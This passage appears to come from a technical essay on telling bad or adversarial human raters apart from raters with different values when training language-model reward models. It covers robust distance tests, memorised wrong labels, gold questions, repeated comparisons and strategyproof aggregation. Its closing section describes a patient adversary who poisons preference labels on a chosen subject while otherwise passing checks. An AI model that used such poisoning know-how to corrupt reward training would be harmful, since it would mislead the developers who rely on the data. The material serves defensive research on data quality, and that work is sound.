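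Suppose 227 raters give 50 labels each, there are 4,096 whitened features, and few raters are bad. The average signed vector contains more noise than signal, because the true mean contributes only 0.16 of its squared length of about 0.52. If each rater's score is the inner product of the rater's vector and this average, the score is biased upward because the average includes the rater's own labels. The other raters' labels contribute about 1.1 for an honest rater and −1.1 for a reversed one. The rater's own labels add about 2.6 in both cases, so even a reversed rater gets a positive score and appears to agree with the crowd.

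The remedy is to leave each rater out of the average used to score that rater. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the score then flags about 80% of reversed raters, compared with 3% for the elliptical distance. It flags only about a quarter of random raters, down from 76% when the direction is known.

### Features that move during training

We have so far treated the features as fixed, but fine-tuning a reward model changes them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) compares the internal representations of fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter reward models with those of the original language model, and finds that fine-tuning changes them most in the middle and final layers. A linear reward uses the final-layer features.

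If training only stretched or rotated the feature space, an affine equivariant estimator would still give the same distances. Regularised estimators don't have this protection, because their target matrix stays the same while the features change. If a developer adds up signed vectors during training, raters whose comparisons came at different times will have vectors computed from different features, so they can look different even if they have identical preferences. The developer can avoid this by recomputing every rater vector with the same version of the network.

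Freezing the network used to measure distances is simpler. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* does this in its method for excluding suspicious labels, so that distances reflect the meaning of the texts and not the current state of training. The method matches labels with predictions for similar texts and leaves the share that fits worst unmatched.

The reward model can also use frozen features, which seems to work best when labels are scarce or poor. In *Reusing Embeddings*, small networks on frozen embeddings matched or outperformed fine-tuned language models when about 45% of the labels were wrong. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) found that freezing its learned features helped when there were few comparisons, but that fine-tuning did better with enough data.

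A compromise is to penalise changes in the features instead of forbidding them. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* trained an eight-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3 comparisons labelled by a one-billion-parameter model. Penalising changes in the final layer raised accuracy from 75.7% to 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A penalty a hundred times stronger kept the features closer to the original but gave lower accuracy.

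One can also use frozen features to screen raters and then fine-tune the reward model freely. This keeps the distances stable, but it has the same weakness as projection, because fine-tuning may develop features that the screening did not measure.

### Memorised labels

Methods that look for labels contradicting the fitted reward can fail for a different reason. A large network can fit the wrong labels individually, so they no longer contradict the reward. Even the last layer can do this on a small dataset. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a linear rule in p dimensions can usually fit random labels on up to about 2p points. With 4,096 features, that is about 8,000 comparisons. Fine-tuning adds far more capacity. Verhoeven and colleagues adjusted 22.5 million weights on PRISM's 57,900 preference pairs, or nearly 400 weights per pair.

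Their training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass through the data, which they took as a sign that the model had memorised every pair. Validation accuracy peaked after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. *Command A* (2025), a report by the AI company Cohere on its language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in its reward models' performance on a second pass over the same data.

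Memorisation also corrupts estimates of rater reliability. In the earlier RE-PO example, a label had an estimated 50% chance of being correct when its rater's reliability was 0.9 and the model gave it a probability of 0.1. If the model memorises the label and raises that probability to 0.95, the estimate rises to 99%, even if the label is wrong. Once the model has memorised every label, every rater looks perfectly reliable, including the reversed ones.

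Wrong labels take time to damage a model. *Planning to Learn* (2026) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with 30% of the labels flipped. With ordinary training, the probability given to the flipped labels dipped early and then rose for the rest of training, so wrong labels are easiest to find near the dip. For reward models, the period for finding them may be fairly long. With 20% of labels flipped, Cho and colleagues extended the ordinary training that precedes PLC-DPO's corrections from 7% to 30% of the run, and the AUROC for detecting flips stayed at 0.73.

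However, stopping early doesn't make the fitted reward a good reference. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped labels in Anthropic's HH data. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin for DeBERTa, a small language model, while the larger Gemma-2-2B reached that point at 33%. Smaller margins make each contradiction weaker evidence of a wrong label. Swapping half the labels leaves no information about preferences, but the reward still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length. A rater who always picks the longer answer would look reliable when judged against such a reward.

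Luo and colleagues describe the opposite problem later in training, when margins grow and a fixed cut-off on the raw margins flags more and more comparisons. RW-DPO therefore divides the margins by their current spread. Its consistency theorem assumes the number of features stays fixed as the dataset grows, so the theorem doesn't cover a network with enough capacity to memorise the labels.

Having several raters per comparison gives some protection against memorisation. If three raters choose A and one chooses B, the model can't fit all four labels, because it assigns the pair a single margin. Its best fit gives A a probability of 75% and the dissenting label 25%. In HH and PRISM, each comparison has one rater, so nothing prevents the model from fitting every label. Rater vectors computed from frozen features avoid memorisation altogether, since they don't use a fitted reward, but their detection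 power is weak, as calculated above.

A more general solution is to judge each rater's labels with a model that never trained on them. Verhoeven and colleagues used this design to measure memorisation. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the raters, leaving each rater out of five, and compared the probability of a label with and without its rater in the training data. The design requires 25 training runs, and the held-out estimates are noisy because each averages only five models.

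Labels that a model can fit in training but can't predict when held out are not necessarily wrong. In PRISM, many pairs with such labels had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. The reward models had learned to favour long, compliant answers, so they had to memorise the cases where a rater sensibly preferred a brief answer or a refusal. In Community Alignment, held-out predictions were much worse for raters with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these raters had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the organisers added to include more people with less education.

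## How can a bad rater be told from one with different values?

An elliptical model has one centre, so a rater far from it looks suspect whatever the reason for the distance. Suppose all raters are honest and careful, but 85% prefer brief answers and 15% prefer detailed ones. In the earlier example with ten whitened features, let every rater's mean signed vector be 0.32 along a quality feature and, along answer length, −0.24 for the majority and +0.24 for the minority. Both vectors then have norm 0.4, so the two groups have equally strong preferences.

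At 50 labels, a taste for detail adds 12.3 to the average squared distance from the majority's centre, while random labelling adds 9.5. The test that flags 1% of majority raters therefore flags about 41% of raters who like detail and 30% of those who label at random. At 200 labels, it flags practically everyone who likes detail. In a crowd of 1,000 with no bad raters, a developer who trusted the test would discard 150 people because they like detail and eight or nine others by chance. Discarding them would raise the crowd's average preference for brevity by 43%, from 0.168 to 0.24.

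Methods that give each rater one reliability number have the same problem. The minority's position along the majority's mean corresponds to a reliability of 0.64, the same as for a rater who guesses on 72% of comparisons. Methods that allow negative trust can be worse. On comparisons that differ only in length, the TriTrust method of Hosseini and colleagues would give the minority negative trust and count their votes for detail as votes for brevity.

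Even methods designed for varied raters may assume a shared order. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) lets raters differ in almost any way, but requires that for each pair of items, every rater is more likely to favour the same one. A minority that prefers the other item violates this assumption.

### Why the labels can't settle it

The distribution of rater vectors in the example is

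$$P = 0.85\,P_{\text{brief}} + 0.15\,P_{\text{detailed}}.$$

This describes two groups with different tastes, but it is also Huber's mixture with ε = 0.15 and Q equal to the minority's distribution. Since Q can be any distribution, we can describe any minority as contamination, and vice versa. Both descriptions give every dataset the same probability, so no test on the labels can distinguish them, even with unlimited data and known rater identities.

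The same ambiguity exists within one person. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as attention times the reward difference, plus a default habit, and proves that any rewards can fit the choice probabilities if the habits are chosen to match. Someone who picks the longer answer 80% of the time may value detail, or may have no preference and click on the longer text out of habit.

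Anonymous labels don't show whether there is a minority with different preferences. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) assume each rater has a stable leaning on each question, from −1 (always B) to 1 (always A). They distinguish the average leaning μ, the variance τ of the leaning between raters, and the share α of judgments that would be a tie or a refusal if the interface allowed it. Anonymous forced choices determine only μ. A 50:50 split could come from raters who all choose at random, from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or from raters who all consider A and B tied.

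Asking the same rater twice reveals τ, because

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}),$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that two raters disagree and that one rater disagrees with themselves. Suppose people who like brevity pick the brief answer 80% of the time and the others pick it 20% of the time, so that it gets 71% of the votes. Two random raters disagree 41% of the time, but one rater's two answers disagree only 32% of the time, which gives τ = 0.18. If everyone leaned 71:29, both figures would be 41%.

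If μ is known accurately, about a hundred repeated pairs would put this τ two standard errors above zero. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee would require roughly 18,000 repeated pairs for one question, because it relies on worst-case inequalities. Their formula also assumes that raters judge afresh the second time, so a rater who remembers the first answer and repeats it will appear to have a firm view.

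A large τ shows that disagreement is persistent, but it doesn't show that the disagreement deserves weight, because a rater who always clicks on the longer answer without reading can also produce persistent disagreement.

### How much of the disagreement has structure

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts. They report that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (The figures come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale.)

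But people in the same group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity within every group. Other studies found even weaker links with background. In *Who and What?* (2026), a study of harmful-language labels, the only rater characteristic with a robust effect on its own was a score for how much someone's morality centres on care. The 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) chose between possible actions in everyday scenarios, and their tendency to favour a given trait was consistent across demographic groups. Demographics therefore seem a poor substitute for asking individuals what they prefer.

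Raters' differences in values are clearer when the responses they compare are written to express different values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 15,000 people in five countries chose between such responses, for example religious and secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country, while the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences. Four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included one with traditional values 15% of the time, and 60% of the time when the prompt asked for diverse values. If neither response in a comparison expresses traditional values, a rater who holds them can't show it, so a dataset without outliers is weak evidence that raters agree.

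A striking figure can arise from random ratings. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged whether responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three responses and three raters per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two raters accepted more than one response. This is close to the 80% expected if participants had accepted responses at random at their overall rate of 65%. Their written justifications are better evidence of structure in the ratings, because some gave coherent local or cultural reasons for accepting responses that a single-winner rule would discard.

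### Should outliers count less?

One position is that a reward model should recover a shared standard. A wrong dose or an invented citation is an error no matter how many raters prefer it, and contradictory labels can damage training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences learned spurious cues such as text format, and that clear annotation guidelines improved the models. On this view, a rater who departs from the standard should lose influence, whatever the motive.

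An elliptical estimator finds the centre of the raters' judgments, which isn't the standard when most raters share an error. A developer who can state the standard can test raters against it directly, and has little need to infer it from the majority's judgments.

Others want a reward model to represent a population, in which case discounting outliers underrepresents minority views. Fleisig and colleagues found evidence that this happens in practice. They tested three common filters on two datasets whose organisers had identified spammers by other means: 19 of 123 raters of chatbot safety, and 40 of 207 respondents to a survey of crowdworkers. On the survey, no filter classified people better than keeping everyone. On both datasets, removing more than about 5% of raters moved the average label away from that of the genuine raters. Keeping disagreement can also improve models by conventional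 measures. In Ali and colleagues' experiments, training on all ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes.

But keeping the minority's labels doesn't give the minority the answers it wants. In the 80:20 example, it lowers the margin in favour of the brief answer from 1.39 to 0.90. The brief answer still scores higher, and with a penalty of β = 0.1, reinforcement learning ideally multiplies its odds by nearly 8,000. The minority's labels matter mainly when brevity competes with another quality, such as completeness.

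Averaged labels also don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the 85% prefer brevity by a margin of 1 and the 15% prefer detail by a margin of 6. The average margin slightly favours detail (0.90 against 0.85), but brief answers get 62% of the votes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, so pooling everyone's labels isn't a neutral way to represent them.

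The third option is to learn different rewards for different people. People who like detail could then get detailed answers without imposing them on anyone else. General reward models have room to improve at predicting individual users' preferences. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this, a seven-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored between 66% and 75% in three subject areas.

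Group models give each group its own reward. *MiCRo* (2025) mixes several Bradley–Terry models with weights that depend on the prompt. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes one correct label per group and estimates how often each rater ignores it. In a simulation of 150 raters split 80:20 between two groups, its competence estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one correct label per item. However, NUTMEG requires each rater's group as input and assumes that careful members of a group always agree. That was true in the simulation but is far from true in Ali and colleagues' data.

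Finding the groups from preferences alone is harder. In synthetic tests, *MoPLEx* (2026) found that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models did no better than random guessing when there were more than two groups. Rankings of more than 2k responses were enough to recover k groups, so recovering three groups would require each rater to rank at least seven responses.

Fitting a separate reward for each person avoids grouping raters, but the median PRISM rater gave only 19 labels. The reward models in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers. Trained annotators agreed only moderately on those ratings, so the models may not be the only cause of the low correlation.

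Learning a separate reward for each group of raters also doesn't remove the need to identify bad raters, because coordinated attackers can be fitted as another group with its own preferences. This is fairly harmless if only the attackers receive answers from a model trained on that group's reward, but not if the developer combines the groups' rewards to train one model for everyone.

### Information beyond the labels

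For tasks with checkable answers, the most efficient addition is gold questions, which are comparisons with a known right answer hidden among the ordinary ones. Suppose a careful rater gets each one right 95% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, 99% of careful raters pass, compared with 5% of guessers. The elliptical test in the ten-feature example, by contrast, needed nearly 150 labels to flag 90% of guessers.

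*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends gold questions that have very certain answers and look like the rest of the work. It also shows that testing is much less efficient when raters adjust their effort to the test. The relevant rate is then about 1/√(n log n) for n checked labels, instead of exponential, so going from 100 checks to 400 improves it by a factor of only 2.3. A gold question must not depend on taste, because if its "right" answer is the brief one, it only measures whether a rater agrees with the majority.

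Repeating comparisons can expose careless raters without a known correct answer, and a rater with different values should be as consistent as anyone else. If attentive raters repeat their choice 90% of the time, about ten repeats are enough to separate most of them from guessers. If they repeat it only 68% of the time, it takes about 60.

The repeated items need to be ones that people have a view on. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 involved content that gave no basis for a preference, such as a greeting, and another 14 involved competing ways of judging a response. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Neither kind of inconsistency proves that the rater was careless.

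Some careless raters are very consistent. Fleisig and colleagues found that most known spammers had answer patterns like everyone else's, and that those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time. Repeating questions doesn't catch these raters, but gold questions can if their habitual answer is sometimes wrong.

| Rater | Repeated comparisons | Gold questions | Written reasons |
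|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Fails | Fails | Vague or mismatched |
| Always picks the longer answer, unread | Passes | Fails where the longer answer is wrong | Vague or mismatched |
| Prefers detail | Passes | Passes | Specific to the texts |
| Lies on one subject only | Passes | Passes on other subjects | Plausible |

Written reasons help because a reader can check them against the responses. If a rater chose B "because it explains the side effects" and B never mentions them, the label is unreliable even though the choice is a matter of taste. Community Alignment includes reasons for 44% of its comparisons, and people audited them. Ivey and colleagues describe earlier work that used annotators' explanations to separate errors from valid disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another. Asking a second rater whether the reason fits the texts is more useful than asking which response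 they prefer, because the second question would mostly produce another vote for the majority.

Response times are weaker evidence. At 240 words a minute, reading two 200-word answers takes 100 seconds, so a rater who chooses between them in five seconds hasn't read them. But a slow choice proves little, since a bot can be programmed to wait before choosing.

Developers can also change what they ask raters. A "no preference" button lets them measure α directly. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choosing the best of three responses reveals how preferences for different responses are correlated, which pairwise choices can't. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), raters also say whether a response exceeds each of two fixed quality thresholds, which lets developers estimate both the average reward and its spread. These formats describe the variation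 in preferences better, but someone still has to decide which variation should count.

### Separating facts from tastes

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Many comparisons involve both facts and preferences. For example, a rater may have to choose between a brief answer with the correct drug dose and a detailed one with the wrong dose, and the choice alone doesn't show whether accuracy or detail decided it. Asking separately which answer is correct and which one the rater prefers would let a developer give raters less weight for their errors but not for their tastes.

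An elliptical estimator can make a similar separation by leaving out the features that are matters of taste. In the brevity example, if we drop length before measuring distances, raters who like detail become indistinguishable from everyone else. The test then catches fewer real attackers, flagging about 84% of fully reversed raters at 50 labels, down from 98.5%. Someone also has to decide which features are matters of taste, and length isn't always one of them.

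### What is left against a patient adversary

A patient adversary labels honestly most of the time, gives the same answer when a comparison is repeated, writes sensible reasons and lies only on a chosen subject. Estimating trust from the labels doesn't expose such a rater. In Hosseini and colleagues' simulations, adversaries who acted against the shared preference 25% or 50% of the time ended up with trust near zero or slightly above it, so TriTrust reduced their influence but didn't invert their labels. An adversary who lies on 3% of comparisons would look almost fully reliable.

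If the subject has checkable answers, the developer can add gold questions about it and have several randomly assigned raters judge each sensitive comparison. An adversary with 5% of the accounts would hold a majority on 0.7% of those comparisons with three raters each, and on 0.1% with five. Taking the majority vote doesn't require identifying the adversary, but it does require the honest raters to know the answer.

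On matters of taste, people with real preferences may also have a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training procedure strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Averaging labels isn't strategyproof. In the brevity example with Gaussian features, a rater who likes detail and always picks the longer answer pulls the average towards length 3.3 times as hard as one who answers honestly. An elliptical cut-off helps here because at 50 labels it would flag nearly everyone who exaggerates that much.

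No check on the labels can stop an adversary who exactly imitates an honest rater who prefers detail. The remaining defence is to control who rates and how much weight each group gets. Suppose a separate survey of people with verified identities finds that 15% prefer detail, but 40% of the raters do. The developer can give each rater who prefers detail a weight of 0.375 and each of the others a weight of 1.42, which restores the 15:85 balance without determining who was lying.
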